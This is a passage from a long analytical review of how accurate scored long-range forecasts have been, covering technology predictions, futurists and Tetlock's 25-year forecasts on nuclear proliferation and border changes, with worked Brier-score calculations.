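The scoring process adds further doubt. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, because they were the one in contact with the grantee. Outsiders would be more neutral, but Prieto notes that they would lack background knowledge, that much of the information is confidential, and that their demands could harm relationships with grantees. Unscored predictions were often attached to active grants, so they may differ from the scored ones. Only 2% of predictions were about bad outcomes, too few to test whether staff were too optimistic.

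None of the scored predictions was a long-range forecast. Recording began in early 2016 and the scoring stopped in March 2022, so the longest possible horizon was about six years. The first ten-year forecasts could not have come due until 2026, and Prieto says very few predictions concerned events decades away. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, says its grantmakers often make predictions, but its copy of the post still has the 2022 figures and its forecasting page gives no newer scores. Prieto later analysed a separate set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, but those that had resolved by June 2023 were at most about four years old.

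### "Feasible" for whom, and on which questions?

Several people who replied to the 2019 post agreed with Sanders that the question in its title has no single answer, because the answer depends heavily on what is being forecast. One commenter concluded that, to show long-range forecasting is feasible at all, researchers should start with the most favourable case, in which the best available forecasters answer the easiest questions, and then find out how far the success extends. Another reader doubted that accuracy must always fall as the horizon lengthens, because if share prices tend to return to a long-run growth path, a forecast of their value could be more accurate at five or ten years than in the near term.

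Some replies separated calibration from discrimination. The commenter who wanted to start with easy questions argued that if Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether its own staff could make useful long-range forecasts, it should check their calibration and not worry about low discrimination. A forecaster who says 50% on most questions and 90% on one may have an AUC barely above chance, but the 90% is still useful if it can be trusted.

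Another reader thought that calibration could also shorten the wait to learn how skilled long-range forecasters are. If forecasters are known to be well calibrated at twenty years, the probabilities they state today show how well they can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A calibrated forecaster who always says 10% or 90% should expect a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for one who always says 40% or 60%. This reader was fairly optimistic that calibration would hold up, because Tetlock's 2005 figures were similar for short and long horizons.

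However, an overconfident forecaster also gives extreme probabilities, and would look skilled by this method until the outcomes were known. Open Philanthropy's staff leaned toward overconfidence on questions mostly a few years out, and Dillon's results suggest that calibration may get worse at longer horizons.

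## How accurate were technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Across several studies that scored old technology forecasts, the hit rates for forecasts made more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread probably comes from how the studies defined a hit. In the study with the lowest rate, a forecast counted as a hit only if the event happened close to the predicted year, while in the study with the highest, the technology only had to exist by then. Forecasts about computing did better than others in three of the studies, though all three cover the same few decades of rapid progress in computers.

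### Why a 50% hit rate says little

Suppose two people each published 20 forecasts for the year 2000, and ten of each person's came true. Suppose informed people at the time would have given a safe forecast a 95% chance and a long shot a 10% chance.

| | Safe forecasts | Long shots | Hits an informed person would expect | Actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
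| Second forecaster | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Two sets of forecasts can both have a hit rate of 50% even if one did no better than an informed person would have expected and the other did extraordinarily well. To tell them apart, we need to know how many of the forecasts in each set were easy when they were made.

The stated probabilities matter too. If the first forecaster's ten hits were the ten safe forecasts, putting 95% on those and 10% on the long shots would have given a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.006. Putting 90% on all twenty would have given the poor score of 0.41 worked out in the previous section.

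### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

The best-known list of such forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They named 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list after that period ended.

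Eight experts from industry and academia independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 for a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. Muehlhauser, who re-examined the results in 2016, thought the method reasonable enough that there was little point in repeating it.

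The cutoff may have penalized forecasts that were correct but unremarkable. Such a forecast earned a 2, exactly at the cutoff. If seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for "not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would count as a miss. The judges disagreed most about vaguely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which almost anything could satisfy.

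Kahn and Wiener, unusually, gave some indication of how confident they were. They wrote that for each of their 100 innovations, one could find a responsible opinion that there was "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser infers that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to come true. His evidence is their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each innovation on the first list should have had a probability above 83%.

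On that reading, they were far too confident. If they had put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45. More generously, they may have agreed only that each innovation had "a great likelihood", which might mean as little as 65%. That would still give a score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% throughout.

The book also says it does not attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future", which makes it awkward to score. Muehlhauser argues in a footnote that this disclaimer applies to the book's broad scenarios, not its lists of technologies. Even if he is right, nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell whether an informed reader of the time would have done better or worse than 45%.

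### Forecasts that had to come true on time

Albright's judges looked at one famous book, while a team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, collected forecasts from many documents and checked when each event had happened. The team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

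In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report the study's hit rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for forecasts 11 or more years ahead. They add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts beyond 20 years as outliers, so the 14% figure does not cover 30-year forecasts.

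Carie Mullins, one of the group, extended the work for the US Defense Department in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-range forecasts again did better than medium- and long-range ones, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess.

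The follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned gave a different picture of horizon. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored 435 forecasts at horizons of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They included United Nations projections, two NASA studies and *The Year 2000* itself. Overall, 152 of the 435 succeeded, or 35%. The rate hardly changed with horizon:

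| Horizon | Forecasts | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 42 | 33% |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 94 | 36% |

It would be easy to conclude from this table that forecasts get no worse after the first decade. But the allowed error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so a forecaster whose typical error tripled between the two horizons would keep the same hit rate. At most, the table suggests that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. (Where a forecast gave its own range of dates, Mullins used that instead.)

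Even that is uncertain because of the flaw described in the previous section, of treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Checking the forecasts also involved guesswork, as 41% of them needed moderate or heavy interpretation. One from 1964 said that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the researchers assumed that they must be misreading the forecast.

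Hit rates also vary widely between samples. Using the same 30% rule, these researchers found a success rate of 14% at long horizons in one sample and about 35% in another. The second sample's inclusion of demography and economics does not explain the gap, because its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The hit rate evidently depends heavily on which documents are chosen.

Mullins reports that long-range forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too early as one that was too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same in their sample. Mullins's result does not rule out an overall bias toward optimism about new technology, because it measures error as the gap between the predicted and actual dates, which leaves out events that have never happened. Forecasts of those events were all too early.

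### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They gathered 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists independently judged the statements in their own fields. Each statement received between four and ten judgments, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

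Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from politics. The standard is sensible for research planning, but it makes it much easier for a forecast to count as correct. For example, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 counted as a success if the technology arrived in 2005. The same forecast would have failed under the 30% rule, which required the technology to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

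Other choices could have raised or lowered the score. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible by 2020, if research goes well" became "will be available by 2020", which probably made some forecasts look worse. They also published in 2018, two years before the deadline. On the other hand, some of the statements contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another said that no ground or air platform would have one. A list that includes both sides of a disagreement will contain some correct forecasts even if the forecasters had no skill.

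Kott and Perconti also did not count new technologies that no one on their list had predicted, which they regard as a far more serious gap. The other studies have the same gap. A hit rate covers only what people predicted, so a forecaster who foresaw ten minor improvements and missed the most important invention of the period would score 100%.

*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a short piece published by the NATO Defense College in May 2025, puts accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. This appears to restate the same researchers' earlier result, so it should not count as a second confirmation. In the earlier result, the figure rose to 81% if half credit counted as a hit, and to 89% if a forecast only had to name a promising direction for research.

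### Thirty years of mental health care

Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked a much smaller set of forecasts from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. According to Kott and Perconti, the experts predicted in 1981 that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right.

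Each prediction was a yes or no, so the panel's score of 13 out of 18 can be compared with random guessing. Coin tosses would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the panel probably did better than chance. But chance is a weak benchmark. Someone who had answered "it won't happen" to all 18 would have got between 4 and 14 right, depending on which five predictions the panel got wrong, and 14 would have beaten the panel's 13.

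The table compares the long-range results.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate | What the result can and cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% | Strong evidence of overconfidence if the authors meant 83% or more. No evidence on whether others would have done better. |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% | Long-range forecasts did worse than shorter ones under the same rule. No evidence beyond 20 years. |
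| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon, or within a stated range | 35% | Weak evidence that errors grew in proportion to the horizon. No clear evidence on which method is best. |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Many of the predicted systems existed by the deadline. No evidence on timing or on missed technologies. |
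| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care, 30 years ahead | Yes-or-no prediction proved right | 72% | Probably better than a coin toss. Possibly no better than always saying "no". |

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

People usually discuss the accuracy of individual futurists by citing famous successes. In 1964, Isaac Asimov predicted what life would be like in 2014, and when that year came, the press widely called his predictions accurate. Kott and Perconti pointed out that these verdicts were anecdotal and said they knew of no proper scoring of the predictions.

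Arb Research, a research consultancy, later scored predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the results as a sign that long-range prediction is not hopeless. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed predictions by several futurists, came to a less favourable view.

Old forecasts are hard to score, partly because readers must decide what the writers meant. Readers who checked individual scores compared their interpretations of Heinlein, asking for example whether a side comment about retiring to the Moon implied mass space travel. A strict reader and a generous one can score the same page very differently. Choosing whom to score is also a problem, because writers often become famous as futurists for their best guesses. Kott and Perconti recommend scoring many forecasters together because one exceptionally prescient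 person could distort our idea of what is normal.

Karnofsky also contrasted the writers' predictions with recent work on transformative AI, which includes surveys of hundreds of researchers and reports that took thousands of hours. If casual predictions did tolerably well, it is plausible that careful ones would do better, but the scored forecasts provide little evidence of this. Muehlhauser picked the documents in the 2018 study partly for their analytical rigour, and only about a third of their forecasts succeeded. That study's scoring had problems, however, so its low hit rate doesn't show that care is useless.

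### Did computing and trend-based forecasts do better?

In three studies, forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not tell why from their data. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

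The gap in the military study is statistically significant, with a P value of 0.0044 or 0.035 depending on whether half credit counts as a hit. Both figures probably overstate the evidence for a difference. Kott and Perconti merged their seven categories into two groups for the test after seeing the difference in the category averages, which makes a low P value more likely. The 81 statements also overlap, and several describe slightly different versions of the same guided weapon.

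Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its trends were already visible in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, and both trends continued. This explanation fits the other two studies, but it also means the three studies aren't independent tests. Anyone who predicted between the 1960s and the 1990s that computers would become cheaper and more widespread was relying on the same long run of progress. The pattern is good evidence that forecasts do well while a strong trend lasts, but weak evidence that people can tell in advance which trends will last. It also concerns computing in general, and forecasts of when AI would reach a given level have a separate record.

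If computing was predictable because its trends were visible, methods based on trends should also do well in other fields. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were the most accurate, and New Space Economy reports the same for the larger 2012 sample. The 2018 results seem consistent with this. Mullins gives hit rates of 48% for forecasts based on quantitative trends, 38% for those based on models and 16% for those based on expert opinion.

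Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 16% figure may not hold for experts in general. For quantitative trends, 19 of the 28 forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* were right, and without that study the hit rate falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models. Mullins also tried to predict a forecast's accuracy from its features, but could not build a model that worked.

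Trend-based methods had their clearest advantage in timing. Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods predicted timing more accurately. Experts may have chosen safer events, and nobody can rule that out without a measure of how hard each event was to predict. But if the difference is real, it matters for AI timelines, which are forecasts of dates and often rest on expert judgment.

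## What did 25-year probability forecasts show when they were scored?

The studies of technology forecasts mostly counted hits and misses, because the forecasters had rarely stated probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues were able to score probabilities, which Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it much better than other well-educated people did, even 25 years ahead. Specialists were no better than others at forecasting changes to national borders, and most of the skill in those forecasts was gone at 25 years. Both findings depend on a small number of events.

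### Slow changes, chosen on purpose

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion supported it. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement or a particular border would move.

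Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give long-range forecasting "a sporting chance". They wanted questions of middling difficulty. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead, while almost anyone could see that Pakistan was likelier than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Including every unlikely candidate, such as Fiji, would have pushed the base rate towards zero, so they kept to countries with a current or abandoned nuclear weapons programme, or with a plausible capacity to build a bomb.

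Participants judged their own expertise. In 1988, four of the 13 agreed that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 rated themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 on a similar question, which reserved those ratings for people who had written on the subject. Nine did the same for border conflict. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, so they were harder for the experts to outperform than members of the public would have been.

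All participants gave probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Some complained that the scale couldn't express small probabilities, and the organisers told them to enter 0 for anything closer to 0 than to 0.1. Zeros made up 65% of all judgments. This rounding hardly affects Brier scores, but it hides differences that matter for rare disasters. For example, the median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, and both would round to 0 on this scale.

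Most participants finished the proliferation questions in about an hour. Few people at the time expected 25-year forecasts to show any skill, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was never a priority. They list small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a rushed schedule among its faults.

### The scores

The table gives the average Brier scores alongside those of two simple benchmarks: always predicting the base rate for that horizon, and always predicting no change.

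| Questions | Horizon | Cases that changed | Experts | Non-experts | Always the base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
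| Borders | 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

At 10 and 25 years, the proliferation experts beat both benchmarks easily, and the non-experts beat them by a smaller margin. The five-year comparison on proliferation means little, because only one of the 42 answers was "yes". On borders, experts and non-experts had the same scores to two decimal places at every horizon.

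The proliferation experts' advantage came mostly from better discrimination. The discrimination term of their score was 0.046, twice the non-experts' 0.023. Both groups were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts. On borders, the non-experts discriminated slightly better, at 0.038 against the experts' 0.033.

All the forecasters look good on a cruder measure, how often they put events on the right side of 50%. They did so about nine times in ten, as Poast (2023) points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on the study. But someone who always said "no" would have been right 92% of the time on proliferation and 85% on borders. The forecasts above 50% are more informative. Proliferation experts made 66 of these and were wrong on 15 (23%), while non-experts made 83 and were wrong on 37 (45%), so the experts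 were not just predicting proliferation more often.

### Lost skill or harder questions?

Every group's score rose, meaning it got worse, as the horizon lengthened. The questions also became more uncertain because the base rates rose, so the worse scores don't by themselves show that foresight declined. On both topics, the score for always stating the base rate rose by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years. The proliferation experts' score rose by only 0.03 over the same period, while both groups' scores on borders rose by 0.09.

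Two other measures help separate skill from base rates. The skill score compares each group with the base-rate benchmark at the same horizon. The gap is the average probability a group gave to cases that changed, minus the average it gave to cases that did not. The figures below are calculated from the paper's rounded tables and do not appear in the paper.

| Group | Skill at 10 years | Skill at 25 years | Gap at 5 years | Gap at 10 years | Gap at 25 years |
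|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 67% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Proliferation non-experts | 33% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Border experts | 36% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Border non-experts | 36% | 12% | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Rounding could move the skill figures by several percentage points, which is enough to explain the fall among proliferation non-experts but not the falls in the other three rows. So skill in those three rows declined between 10 and 25 years, by about a quarter for the proliferation experts and about two-thirds on borders.

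*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a later reply to commentators, also reported AUC, which does not depend directly on the base rate. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for proliferation experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. For forecasts about borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

The proliferation experts' skill score fell while their AUC barely moved and their gap widened, largely because of their forecasts for Iran and Iraq. Averaged over both years, the experts' 25-year forecasts were 52% for Iran and 37% for Iraq, and neither country tested a weapon. The published averages and standard deviations imply that these two countries account for about half of the experts' total squared error at 25 years. The high probabilities worsened their Brier score but hardly affected their AUC, because the experts still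 ranked Iran and Iraq below the countries that did go nuclear.

The widening gap also doesn't show that the experts were better at forecasting over longer periods, because cumulative probabilities rise with the length of the window, and rise fastest for the most likely cases. If two countries had annual chances of going nuclear of 5% and 0.2%, a forecaster who knew these chances exactly would give them 23% and 1% over five years, and 72% and 5% over 25 years. The difference would triple even though the forecaster's knowledge stayed the same.

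### Three countries

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The table has five positive cases at 25 years because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997, while the question about India appeared only in 1988.

The five-year evidence about true positives comes only from Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues reply that a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 0.3 would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. Eleven experts rated Pakistan in 1997, so the 82% appears to mean that nine of them gave it a probability of at least 0.3. Those nine forecast well, but they were all answering the same question.

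For the same reason, the significance tests overstate the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 and an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations for the difference between proliferation experts and non-experts. Their test treats each combination of country, year and horizon as a separate observation, 126 in total. But six of them concern Pakistan, and these are not independent, because anyone who foresaw its nuclear test within 10 years also had to foresee it within 25.

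A single case can also shift the score for border forecasts. Whether the border between China and India changed is debatable, and Tetlock and colleagues scored it as unchanged. When they counted it as changed instead, the 25-year score worsened from 0.15 to 0.17.

They also rescored the forecasts under hypothetical outcomes. If Iran had become a nuclear power by 2022, the experts' lead over the non-experts would have grown slightly, because the experts had given Iran a slightly higher probability of doing so. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, everyone's scores would have been much worse and the experts' lead would have shrunk from about 0.03 to 0.02. These checks suggest that the lead did not depend on one chance outcome, though they concede in their reply that wider proliferation set off by Iran could have quickly erased it.

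### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

The easy countries can't explain the whole difference between the groups. Experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea an average probability of 73% at 25 years and gave Iran and Iraq 45%. Non-experts gave the first three 52% and the other two 48%, so they recognised that all five were dangerous but could hardly tell which would build a bomb. One expert's written reasoning from 1997 shows what the non-experts may have lacked. The expert argued that many states could build a bomb but faced strong pressure not to, that nationalism would outweigh sanctions in South Asia and North Korea, and that Israel and the United States would obstruct the Middle Eastern programmes. The expert thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and it tested a weapon nine years later.

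Poast, one of three political scientists who wrote commentaries, thinks nuclear programmes are so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will miss or misread important signs and tend to underestimate how hard a bomb is to build. Border disputes are more common and take less technical knowledge to understand, so outsiders have more evidence they can use.

Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspects that the non-experts relied on a popular theory of international relations, which holds that states can't depend on anyone else for protection, so those able to build nuclear weapons eventually will. In 1963 President Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear states, but by 2023 there were nine. The average forecasts are consistent with Solingen's explanation. The reply lists eight countries that the theory would consider long-run risks, none of which acquired nuclear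 weapons. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts did for all of them except Germany and Iran, though most of the differences were small, such as 10% versus 5% for Japan.

The reply summarises a more general account from Treisman's *What is predictable?* (2023), in which expertise should help most when the causes of an event are moderately regular. If they are very regular, outsiders can see the pattern too, and if they are very irregular, nobody can. Acquiring a nuclear weapon requires a fairly well-defined set of capabilities and motives, while borders change for many unrelated local reasons. Treisman adds that regularity can sometimes make the long run easier to predict than the short run, citing the effect of economic development on democratisation.

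All three explanations came after the results, and the study's two topics are too few to distinguish between them. If Treisman is right, the useful question about any long-range forecast is how regular the causes of the outcome are, which is hard to answer in advance for an unfamiliar subject.

### Projecting the scores to 50 and 100 years

Tetlock and colleagues extended the scores beyond the data with a log-logistic curve:

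BrS(t) = 1/(1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here *t* is the horizon in years, α is the horizon at which the Brier score reaches 0.5, and β controls how steeply the score rises. The curve starts at 0, on the assumption that forecasters know the present state of the world, and rises towards 1.

Rearranging the formula gives BrS/(1 − BrS) = (t/α)^β, so two points fix the curve. The proliferation experts scored 0.02 at 5 years and 0.05 at 25. The left-hand side rises from 0.0204 to 0.0526, a factor of 2.58, while the horizon grows by a factor of five, so β is about 0.59. Each further doubling of the horizon multiplies the left-hand side by 2^0.59, or about 1.5, which gives scores of about 0.07 at 50 years and 0.11 at 100.

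By the same two-point method, the border forecasts would reach 0.25 after about 68 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted their curve to the average scores on individual questions at all three horizons, and it reaches 0.25 just after 50 years. Drawing the curve through the 10- and 25-year averages instead of the 5- and 25-year averages also gives about 50 years, so choosing between data points that differ by 0.01 can move the estimate by almost two decades.

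The bigger problem is that 0.25 is a weak benchmark. It is the score for answering 50% to every question, which is a terrible strategy for rare events. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the proliferation experts would still beat that strategy comfortably after a century, but always predicting "no change" scored 0.12 on proliferation at 25 years and required no knowledge of individual countries.

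A projected score of 0.11 at 100 years could reflect a lot of skill or none. If countries on the list kept going nuclear at the rate of the first 25 years, about 40% would have done so after a century. The base-rate benchmark would then be 0.24, and a score of 0.11 would mean a skill of about 55%, slightly higher than at 25 years. If no more countries went nuclear, the benchmark would still be 0.10, and the same score would mean that the experts had no skill. The curve can't be used to tell which case is more likely, because it was fitted to scores alone and contains no forecast of the base rate.

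The upper limit of 1 is also implausible. To score 1, forecasters must be certain and wrong about every question, whereas people who know nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time. A curve that rises towards 1 must eventually cross 0.25, so the crossing is not evidence that forecasters will one day do worse than answering 50% every time. niplav's curves had the opposite limitation because they could never rise above 0.25. On the two-point fit, the proliferation experts would take about 575 years to reach 0.25, but no 25-year data set could support that estimate.

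### Nuclear war by 2097

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat, over periods of up to a century. These were the average answers:

| Horizon | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the experts got the better scores, averaging 0.01 over the first two horizons against 0.06 for non-experts (lower is better). This is very weak evidence of skill, because both questions concern the same event, and when an event doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability automatically gets the best score. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, 0.85 against 0.73.

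Tetlock and colleagues therefore warn that whenever experts take a catastrophe less seriously than other people do, the catastrophe will ruin the experts' record if it happens. For such questions they recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It punishes extreme errors much more severely than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both get a Brier score close to 1, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, so a forecaster has a reason to think about the difference.

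The longer forecasts were meant to address whether readers should trust the proliferation experts over the non-experts about 2047 and 2097 if the experts had proved more accurate up to 25 years. The two groups' averages at 50 and 100 years were almost identical, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't change the estimate.

The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because forecasters who start too high and adjust too little for longer windows can still reach a sensible number for the century. A steady 5% chance per decade compounds to 40% over a century, which is exactly what the experts said. A steady 13% per decade compounds to 75%, far above the non-experts' 42%. This comparison is rough, because it uses group averages and the risk need not stay constant, but it fits a general pattern in the data, in which most people raised their probabilities too little as the window grew.

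Tetlock and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that proliferation experts handled this arithmetic better and that coherent thinking goes with accuracy. On their main measure, the average distance between people's later forecasts and the compounded ones, experts did not differ significantly from non-experts (P = 0.31).

Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points at 100 years in both groups. Beliefs about nuclear deterrence predicted their answers far better than expertise did. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war, with a correlation of 0.77 at 100 years. Those who thought it was robust have better scores so far, but this was inevitable because they gave lower probabilities and no war occurred.

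### What each side may claim

Tetlock and colleagues framed the study as a contest between radical sceptics, who think long-range geopolitical forecasting is futile, and "meliorists", who expect it to work on some topics and fail on others. They found some support for both sides. Meliorists can now point to systematic evidence of skill at 25 years, where they previously had only anecdotes. The proliferation experts beat both generalists and the base rate, even though they answered in a hurry.

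Sceptics can object that expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, that the period was fairly calm, and that the organisers picked slow-changing variables to make success possible. Tetlock and colleagues fully accept the last point. They argue that the experts' lead on nuclear proliferation did not come only from easy countries, because it held when the comparison covered just the three countries that went nuclear, and also when it added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The experts therefore did more than rule out unlikely countries such as Sweden, but the result still includes only three actual proliferators.

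Tetlock and colleagues think calling the contest a draw would be too generous to both sides, because each can explain away unwelcome results. Sceptics can dismiss a success as luck, and optimists can blame a failure on poor training or an immature science. They propose that the two sides design studies together and commit beforehand to how far each result would change their minds. For example, sceptics might predict that expertise has zero effect beyond five years, give or take 0.1, while optimists predict an effect of 0.20, give or take 0.15. If both predictions are normal distributions, an effect of 0.40 is about 800 times likelier under the optimists' prediction than under the sceptics'. That would settle the argument if sceptics had really made such a prediction in advance, but Tetlock and colleagues invented both predictions after seeing the result, and the calculation ignores the uncertainty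 in an effect measured on so few events.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, most of all at 25 years. A more complex method, which tries to pool the different information that forecasters hold, did slightly better than the plain average at 5 and 10 years but slightly worse at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised information matters less over 25 years, and that most of the disagreement between forecasters is noise, which averaging cancels out.

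Poast questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score, since a good theory predicts what will happen under stated conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so Poast thinks the forecast looks quite accurate. It would be safer to call it untested, because a conditional forecast can't be scored when its condition isn't met. But Poast's complaint matters to anyone who uses forecasts to make decisions. As the reply acknowledges, a government would learn more from how sanctions change Iran's chance of getting a bomb than from a single overall probability.

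### The next forecasts to come due

The reply suggests a follow-up tournament for 2024 to 2049, which might give non-experts a checklist to see if it turns them into "instant experts". The checklist could ask, for example, whether a state has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think one is worth the sanctions. The organisers would again have to find questions of moderate difficulty, which itself requires forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues say that expertise would have had almost no value if every country had been as hard to predict as Iran.

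The original project seems to have published no newly scored long-range forecasts since the study and the reply. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025), which lists publications into 2026, includes both but no later article whose title suggests new scores. The next forecasts described in the study to come due are the 50-year estimates of nuclear war, which can be scored in 2047, or earlier if someone uses a nuclear weapon.

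## Should accuracy be assumed to fall to chance?

The scored 25-year forecasts showed clear skill on nuclear proliferation and much less on borders. Tetlock's data do not establish the common rule that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond about five years, though people usually trace the rule to him. Whether the experts in his 2005 book fell to chance depends on the definition of "chance", and by one definition they were close to it from the start. Even if the rule were true, it would not be a reason to conclude that AGI is far away.

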